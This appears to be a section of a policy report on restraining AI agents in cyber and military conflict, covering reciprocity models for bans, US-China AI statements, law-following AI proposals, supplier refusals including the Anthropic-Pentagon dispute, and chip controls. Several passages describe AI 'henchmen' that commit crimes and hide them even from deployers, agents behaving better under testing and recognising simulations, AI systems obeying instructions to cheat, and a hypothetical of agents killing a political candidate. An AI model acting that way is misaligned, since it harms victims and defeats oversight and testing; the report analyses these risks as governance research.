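Reciprocity means keeping a rule because the other side keeps it, and only as long as it does. A simple model shows how much patience this takes. In each period, two states choose whether to keep a ban. Each earns 3 if both keep it and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that state earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each state keeps the ban until it sees the other cheat, and then never keeps it again.

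Let w be the weight that a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. A government that cares about next year half as much as this year has a w of 0.5. Keeping the ban is worthwhile if:

3 + 3w + 3w² + … ≥ 5 + w + w² + …

A state that cheats gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later period. The gain equals the total weighted loss when the weights of all later periods add up to 1, which happens at w = 0.5. Any government at least that patient will keep the ban.

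This assumes that the victim sees the breach before the next period. If cheating goes unseen for three periods, the cheat earns 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes w³ ≥ 0.5, so the weight must be at least about 0.79. In the Soviet case, more than 14 years passed between the convention's entry into force and the defection that exposed the programme. With these payoffs and one-year periods, a government would have to weight next year at 0.95 or more to resist a breach it expected to hide for 14 years.

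| What the cheat expects | w must be at least |
|---|---|
| The rival sees the breach after one period | 0.50 |
| The rival sees it after three periods | 0.79 |
| The rival sees it after 14 periods | 0.95 |
| The rival has a one-in-four chance of identifying the cheat in each period | 0.80 |
| The rival sees it after one period, but the breach has a one-in-four chance of winning for good | 0.67 |
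| The same, with an even chance of winning for good | No weight is enough |

The one-in-four chance of identification comes from the detection and tracing rates in the opening example. A fairly patient government could still obey a ban at those odds, but a minister who expects to lose office soon might not.

A decisive advantage destroys the bargain because reciprocity depends on the threat of later retaliation. If one breach lets a state permanently disable its rival's forces, the rival cannot retaliate, and the cheat earns 5 in every period instead of the 3 it would earn if both sides complied. Cheating is then the better choice however patient the government is. In the model, the bargain fails even if a breach has only a 50% chance of being decisive. A state may also break the ban first because it fears that its rival is close to such an advantage.

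A ban can also collapse because a state is wrongly blamed for breaking it. Suppose that each year there is a 20 per cent chance that a criminal gang's attack, or an accident, is blamed on a state that has kept its word, and that this ends the ban. The chance that the ban survives five years is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, even if both governments are honest. They could agree to respond in proportion and then return to restraint, but a milder response also weakens the penalty for deliberate cheating. A reliable way to explain accidents helps more, because it can prevent mistaken retaliation without weakening that penalty.

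The model leaves out other dealings between the two states. A government caught with banned agents might also lose a trade deal, so it would keep the ban at a lower w than the table shows.

### How agents compare with banned weapons

| | Military value | Ease of inspection | Reciprocity | Stigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Poor | Weak when cheating stays hidden | Strong |
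| Chemical weapons | Low against protected troops, higher against civilians | Good for declared stocks | Weak if the victim has none | Strong |
| Landmines | High on a long land border | Fairly good | None with a rival that never joined | Strong, but fading near Russia |
| Agents in computer networks | High | Very poor | Weak when victims can't tell whom to blame | Weak for spying |
| Autonomous weapons | High | Fair for hardware, poor for software | Possible between well-armed states | Growing |
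| Large training projects | Possibly decisive | Fairly good at present | Fails if the winner is safe from retaliation | Weak |

The ratings are rough judgements, but agents that work inside computer networks rate poorly on every condition. They are useful and cheap, so a government gives up a great deal by going without them. They are also easier to hide than a laboratory. An inspector visiting an intelligence agency would find ordinary computers, and staff could move the agents elsewhere in minutes.

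Even an inspector who found the agents could not easily tell what they were for. Artex, the system behind Vapor Panda's attacks, began as a defensive tool. An inspector could learn an agent's purpose from its instructions and logs, but no intelligence agency is likely to show those to a rival. The Soviet vaccine plant posed the same problem, though it had more equipment to inspect.

Espionage presents a more basic problem because it may not fit the model's assumption that both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. Many governments probably value what they learn about their rivals more than they resent what their rivals learn about them. If so, they prefer mutual spying to mutual restraint, and no amount of patience or inspection would make a ban work. Posner's account allows for this, since a state has no reason to keep a rule if it gains from ignoring it even when its enemy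 does the same. That may explain why states have never agreed on a general treaty against peacetime espionage.

A ban on sabotage looks more promising. Two states that depend on electricity would both lose if their agents kept shutting down each other's power grids, so both would be better off with mutual restraint. A blackout is also impossible to hide, although its cause may be unclear. States could ban such effects rather than the tools that produce them. A rule against disabling hospitals or nuclear command systems would apply equally to agents, human hackers and simpler software, and many of the breaches could be noticed without inspecting a model. The deployer would still be hard to identify, and states could place dormant agents in a rival's grid without breaking the rule until the agents acted.

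Autonomous weapons are easier to inspect in some respects, because an army needs factories, stores and trained units for its drones, and satellites and spies can count those. But a drone that waits for a soldier's decision may differ only in its software from one that picks its own target. An army could show inspectors a drone that needs human approval and change its program the next morning. Checking for landmines is simpler, because the treaty bans the object itself.

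States might get round this by banning physical features, such as drones too small to carry anything but a charge meant for one person. That would cover only some autonomous weapons, and at the November conference the leading military powers showed little interest in binding limits on any of them. Autonomous weapons carry more stigma than hacking because many people dislike the idea of a machine deciding to kill. That stigma has led dozens of governments to ask for a treaty, but most of them are not the ones whose restraint would matter most.

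Large training projects are the part of AI development most like the facilities that nuclear inspectors visit, because they still need huge numbers of chips that only a few companies make. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical systems needed to restrict dangerous AI development everywhere. They expect war to be less likely with an Off Switch than in a world where rivals threaten to sabotage one another's projects.

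They also describe it as difficult to implement. Their agenda lists about 400 open research questions, including how governments could check what known computers are doing and which computers they would have to watch after a halt. The same chip can train a new model or run an existing one for ordinary customers, so governments would have to do more than count chips. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because they can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is.

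Training projects are also where a decisive advantage is most likely to matter. If a government believed that finishing first would put it beyond retaliation, its rivals' threat to abandon the ban afterwards would not deter it. Inspection could then preserve the ban only if it exposed the project while rivals still had time to start their own or sabotage the cheat's. They may have that time if the project takes a year in a large datacentre, but not if more efficient methods cut it to a few weeks on scattered machines.

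A treaty on training would not restrict existing agents, so it could not replace a rule about how states use them. But this difference shows that "a ban on AI agents" is too broad to judge as one proposal. States might obey a limit on large projects, or a rule against attacking hospitals, while ignoring a ban on espionage that they also signed.

### What the United States and China have put in writing

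Officials from the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks. China's commerce ministry said the two governments held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade talks in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September for a summit that ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

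Both governments published short statements. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, with AI seventh. The two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

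*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, compares the Chinese and White House wording. The two match closely, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and promises the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text has "in" November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the Chinese statement as "light on details". Neither government's passage on AI limits what either country may do with agents, defines an incident or sets a deadline for the other side to answer.

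A communication channel between Washington and Beijing could still be useful without a ban. If an American agent accidentally damaged a Chinese network, Washington could tell Beijing before it decided how to retaliate, which would help prevent mistaken blame. The channel would do little to stop a deliberate attack, and a guilty government could use it to claim that its attack was an accident. Beijing would have more reason to believe Washington if it also handed over the agent's logs.

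President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a television interview the next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a much more ambitious agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

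China's state news agency, Xinhua, gives a narrower account. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xiong (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The report does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

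| | In a written statement from both governments | In one side's account only |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI; a channel for AI incidents | |
| November 2026 | | Human control of AI (Xinhua); human involvement in military decisions (Bessent) |

Xi and Trump may well have agreed on what Bessent described, but Xi and President Joe Biden had set a firmer precedent in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in their written accounts of the meeting. It was a political promise without inspections, but each side at least knew what the other had accepted.

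Bessent's version is also vague. "Any military decisions" would cover almost everything an army does, while "major military actions" might cover only the start of an attack. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each target, or only that someone gave the agents their orders at the beginning. Vapor Panda's operators instructed their agents at important moments, so their campaign might have satisfied a loose reading of the rule even if an army had run it. Spying on companies and ministries may not count as a military action. In the same interview, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, which suggests he did not expect the agreement to stop them.

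The reported agreement has one strength in common with bans that have survived, because neither government gains much from letting software start a war by mistake. Each therefore has its own reason to keep people involved in the largest decisions, and might have done so without an agreement. A rival could rarely check whether they did, because satellites can't photograph a human approval and a state could invent the record afterwards. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could at least settle on a written text.

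## Restraint by suppliers and by agents built to obey the law

Fines, sanctions and treaties are meant to influence the people who give the orders. If a minister or chief executive orders an attack anyway, subordinates can still stop it by refusing to take part. When AI agents do the work, the refusal has to come from the agents or the company that supplies them.

### Why penalties do not deter an agent

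AI agents don't value money or freedom by default, as Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents*, so fines and prison sentences give them no reason to obey the law. Developers could try to build agents that value these things, but an agent that wanted to keep money for itself would have a conflict of interest with its deployer, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

Arbel and colleagues' proposal for algorithmic corporations requires only the weaker assumption that an agent will protect money it needs for its task. The threat of losing that money might restrain an agent that runs a business for years, but it would hardly affect one that exists only for a single raid. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt writes that developers and users may not want agents that respond to penalties, since such agents might pass up profitable work.

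A deployer's fear of the law therefore affects what its agents do only through the agents it chooses and the instructions it gives them. A worried board can tell its agents to stay within the law. If it doesn't, a loyal agent may treat the law much as Holmes's "bad man" does, caring only about the penalties. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a law-review article, calls such an agent an "AI henchman". It commits crimes when they would earn its deployer more than they cost, and avoids them otherwise.

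Such an agent in effect applies Becker's formula for its deployer, and it can also lower p, the chance of a sanction. According to the article, a henchman might have an erasable memory, and might conceal a crime even from its deployer, who could then truthfully deny knowing of it.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

A law-following AI serves its deployer loyally but refuses illegal orders. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place duties directly on such agents without giving them rights. They compare an agent to a knife, which we don't blame for a stabbing, but which we could reasonably require to retract its blade if it could recognise a murder. The people who build and use agents would remain responsible for them, and would also have to ensure that the agents follow the law.

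Human subordinates already work under similar rules. American soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, and people acting on someone else's behalf have no duty to follow instructions that could expose them to legal sanctions.

Many offences require a guilty mind, which an agent may not have. The article suggests that courts could infer an agent's intent from its instructions and its recorded reasoning. Lawmakers could instead write rules for agents that don't require intent, so an agent would break a rule by making a false statement to obtain someone's property. This would settle whether the agent had followed the law, but not what its deployer knew.

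The article gives priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic rules on civil wrongs, rather than requiring agents to obey every law perfectly. It makes its strongest case for agents that exercise government power.

Anthropic and OpenAI already tell their models to avoid illegal acts, but the attack on Hugging Face shows how unreliable this restraint can be when a developer leaves out its usual safeguards. Those safeguards can make agents much more likely to refuse, but a deployer that controls the safeguards can remove them.

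### The check that human staff provide

A leader who wants to break the law usually needs help from people such as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse or go to the authorities. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this an important protection against tyranny. In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, an American president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election opponent. The agents take over the candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human officers given that order would have risked prison, and any of them could have exposed the president in return for a lighter sentence.

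The more people an attack needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse or report it. If it needs ten people and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all ten cooperate is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If agents that always obey replace eight of them, the chance rises to 81 per cent.

Volkswagen's employees kept quiet for years, so real staff may be less of an obstacle than these figures imply. But in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, AI systems were more likely than human helpers to carry out instructions to cheat. Warnings against dishonesty reduced the AI systems' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

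Law-following agents could restore the check and might even strengthen it, because a thousand copies of a model that reliably refuses an order would all refuse it. But because the copies behave alike, anyone who learned to bypass one copy's refusal could probably bypass them all.

### Making deployers use law-following agents

Lawmakers could require people to develop, possess, deploy or use only agents that follow the law. They could punish violations after an agent has done harm, but violations can be hard to detect and prove, and firms may be too poor to pay. American law also shields the government and its officials from many lawsuits. The article therefore favors making deployers show that an agent follows the law before they may use it for government work or other dangerous purposes. Its case for requiring such approval from private firms is more tentative, and it suggests that a duty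 to disclose how reliably their agents obey the law might be enough.

Checks before deployment could greatly reduce the penalty needed for deterrence. The raiding firm in the opening example expects a net gain of $90 million and has a one-in-ten chance of punishment. Suppose inspectors have an even chance of finding its unapproved agents before the raid, and a court punishes possessing them as heavily as the raid. The expected net gain falls to $45 million, because inspectors prevent the raid half the time. The chance of punishment rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. A penalty above about $82 million would then deter the firm, compared with $900 million without inspections.

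An even chance may be optimistic. A firm planning a raid could submit a well-behaved agent for approval and use a different one for the attack. Agents may also behave better in tests than in use, and some already show signs of recognising when they are in a simulation.

The article also proposes keeping lawless agents from achieving their goals. Courts could let people cancel contracts that such an agent tricked them into, and Congress could void official decisions made by untested agents. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked a certificate. These measures might work well against fraud and abuse of office, but they would do less against theft, because a firm can copy a rival's designs without a contract or an official decision.

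### Why lawless agents make agreements harder

O'Keefe made a different argument for law-following agents in an earlier blog post, *Law-Following AI 3*. A company or state can act only through agents of some kind, so rivals who want to make a deal must trust each other's agents as well as each other.

The post describes two hypothetical companies, X and Y, that lead the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the work people do. They consider sharing the profits from AGI if both adopt minimum safety measures, so that neither has to neglect safety to win. But X fears that Y will build an agent and tell it to maximise the value of Y's shares. That agent could create another agent to earn money secretly and post cheques directly to Y's shareholders. Because the money would bypass Y's accounts, X would struggle to claim its share even if it found out. Y's agent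 might also corrupt the courts.

Suppose companies X and Y each expect to earn $30 billion if they race, $50 billion if both keep the agreement, and nothing if they comply but the other cheats. X should sign only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that Y and its agents will comply.

O'Keefe suggests terms that might provide that confidence:

- Both companies use only law-following agents for advanced work and instruct them that the agreement binds them.
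- A neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, checks the agents and how each company develops them.
- If a term is unclear, both sides adopt the reading that restricts the agents more.
- Neither company uses AI against the other in a legal dispute unless the other has equal access to it.

O'Keefe concedes that such a deal would probably not be foolproof. The inspector can examine only the agents that Y reveals, so Y could hide one. The terms would work better against agents that cheat on their own initiative, or on the orders of a few managers, than against a company that planned to cheat from the start.

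The argument is weaker for states. Two governments have no common court to enforce their agreement, and their intelligence agencies are unlikely to let a rival's inspectors examine their AI agents. Law-following agents could still reduce the accidental breaches that make a ban fragile. A government might also find its rival's promise more believable if the promise were part of the rival's own law, which the rival's agents would have to obey.

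### Whose law the agent obeys

A reader of O'Keefe's post asked which country's law an agent should follow, since laws can conflict, as European and American rules on personal data do. O'Keefe replied that researchers should first make AI able to apply any given legal system, and agreed that how to choose between systems was an unsolved problem. Deployers might also move their agents to whichever country had the weakest rules.

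The choice matters much more for states than for firms:

| Order | If the agent follows only its deployer's law | If it also follows the target country's law |
|---|---|---|
| A firm orders a raid on a foreign rival | Usually refuses | Refuses |
| An intelligence agency orders the theft of a foreign ministry's files | Usually obeys | Refuses |
| A government orders illegal spying on its own opponents | Refuses | Refuses |
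| An American company attacks a foreign gang under the new federal programme | Obeys | Probably refuses |

Most countries punish hacking, so building agents to obey the law would prevent most hacking by firms, whether the agents followed foreign law too or only their own country's. An agent that obeyed foreign law could hardly spy abroad, and no intelligence agency would buy it. An agent that followed only its own country's law could still spy abroad under the exemptions that governments write for themselves. Law-following AI could therefore protect citizens from their own government while doing little to protect foreigners from it.

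Even that protection depends on who interprets the law. The American president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require government AI agents to reject those interpretations. If an agent has to accept whatever the president's lawyers say, a president could get it to treat an order as lawful by having those lawyers approve it.

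Where the law is unclear, an agent might predict what a court would decide. According to the article, this helps little with rules that bind the executive but rarely reach a court. The disagreement between France and Britain over sovereignty in cyberspace raises the same difficulty. The article also acknowledges that agents must take some legal risks to be useful. But an agent that took a 5 per cent risk of breaking the law on each of 200 jobs would break it ten times on average.

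Agents may also find profitable gaps in the law before legislators can close them. For example, pricing agents might keep prices high without an agreement to do so.

The same reader raised the problem of unjust laws, writing that an AI that rigidly followed the law in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis. O'Keefe agreed that the problem needs more study, and the later article acknowledges that law-following agents could become tools of repression in a dictatorship. Kolt also warns that if agents enforced every rule perfectly, people could no longer resist bad laws through civil disobedience.

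Part of this problem goes away if agents have a duty to refuse illegal acts but no duty to enforce the law against others, such as by reporting them. But a dictatorship could pass a law that required reporting, and the agent would then need some limit besides the law. The article allows for such limits but argues that the law deserves priority because democratic lawmaking has more legitimacy than the values of a few people at AI companies.

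### Suppliers that refuse

Suppliers can set limits even when the law does not require them to. Leading American developers forbid customers to use their models for hacking or fraud, and they close the accounts of people they catch. This restrains attackers mainly by denying them access to the models, since losing an account is a much lighter penalty than a fine. Customers can evade a ban with fraudulent accounts, like those that Anthropic says Chinese developers used to copy its models.

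One supplier's refusal also achieves little if another will sell to the same customer. If five companies sell suitable agents and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is about 33 per cent.

Refusal can still help if the willing supplier's agents are weaker. In the opening example, suppose the weaker agents cut the expected gain from $100 million to $60 million. The net gain falls from $90 million to $50 million, and the penalty needed to deter the raid falls from $900 million to $500 million.

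### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government customer can punish a supplier for refusing. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

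After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That would be at least ten times the value of the contract.

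Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" for the company's views (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, which lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it for defence work.

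The Pentagon argues that it cannot rely on a model whose maker might restrict it during an operation. The appeals court found this fear reasonable, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes a related passage about the risk that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block functions the department considered part of the contract. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a president but not the managers of an AI company.

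Anthropic replies that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had apparently not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

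Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about uses that might be legal, so a law-following agent would not have settled the dispute in Anthropic's favour. Such an agent would do anything lawful, which on paper is what the Pentagon asked for. But it would refuse orders it judged illegal, perhaps during an operation, and Katsas's concern about unexpected shutdowns also applies to those refusals. A government that wants certainty in battle may resist any agent that can refuse orders.

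The department also had other suppliers, including OpenAI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, as of 11 September, the department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Anthropic's refusal therefore disrupted the department's work for some months, but the department still had access to advanced AI. Other suppliers have now seen that refusing can hurt a company. Chinese developers probably have even less freedom to refuse, since a 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

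### Control of computing power

Agents also need computer chips, which gives governments another way to restrain them. O'Keefe and colleagues note that advanced AI chips are relatively easy to detect and count, and that few companies make them. They suggest that manufacturers could one day build chips that run only agents certified as law-following, much as an iPhone can restrict which apps its owner installs. The restriction wouldn't cover chips already in use, and a state that makes its own chips could leave it out.

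Existing controls are much cruder. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using chips they could not import by renting them in other countries. As of 3 December, Congress was considering stricter controls, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

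The rule could slow the training of new Chinese models. According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. If a company releases a model every six months, its newest model is on average three months old. Yearly releases raise that average to six months, so the change would put Moonshot roughly another three months behind.

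The rule would do much less to stop attacks with existing models. An intrusion like Vapor Panda's needs so little computing that the attacker could probably rent it in amounts too small to count as significant. The rule also doesn't restrict American deployers or Chinese companies that use chips inside China.

The rule is also a poor deterrent, because it treats a Chinese hospital and a Chinese hacking contractor alike. A company that loses access however it behaves has no reason to behave better. Like the export sanctions that Yoo and Lee studied, the rule might even increase spying. Officials could give it some deterrent effect by licensing data centres that identify their customers, keep records and cut off anyone who attacks others.

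### Deployers that need no supplier

A state or company that trains its own model can decide what the model refuses. Only a few can afford to train a leading model, but they include some of the deployers this report is most concerned with. Their main internal checks are their staff and the fear of losing control of their agents.

Everyone else can turn to an open-weight model. Its developer cannot cut off their access, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The effect of a refusal by the leading suppliers therefore depends on how far open models lag behind theirs.

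Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. On 16 October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated a larger gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

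The estimates come from different tests and dates, so they do not prove that open models are weaker at hacking than at other work. Both also understate the lead of the top developers, which have stronger unreleased models.

On these figures, an attacker whom every closed supplier refused would be limited to open models as capable as the best models of three to seven months earlier. That lag is a real handicap against a well-defended bank that fixes new weaknesses within days, but it matters much less against a water utility that has not updated its equipment for years. Closed suppliers could make better use of their lead by giving defenders early access to new models, so that defenders can find and fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with open models.
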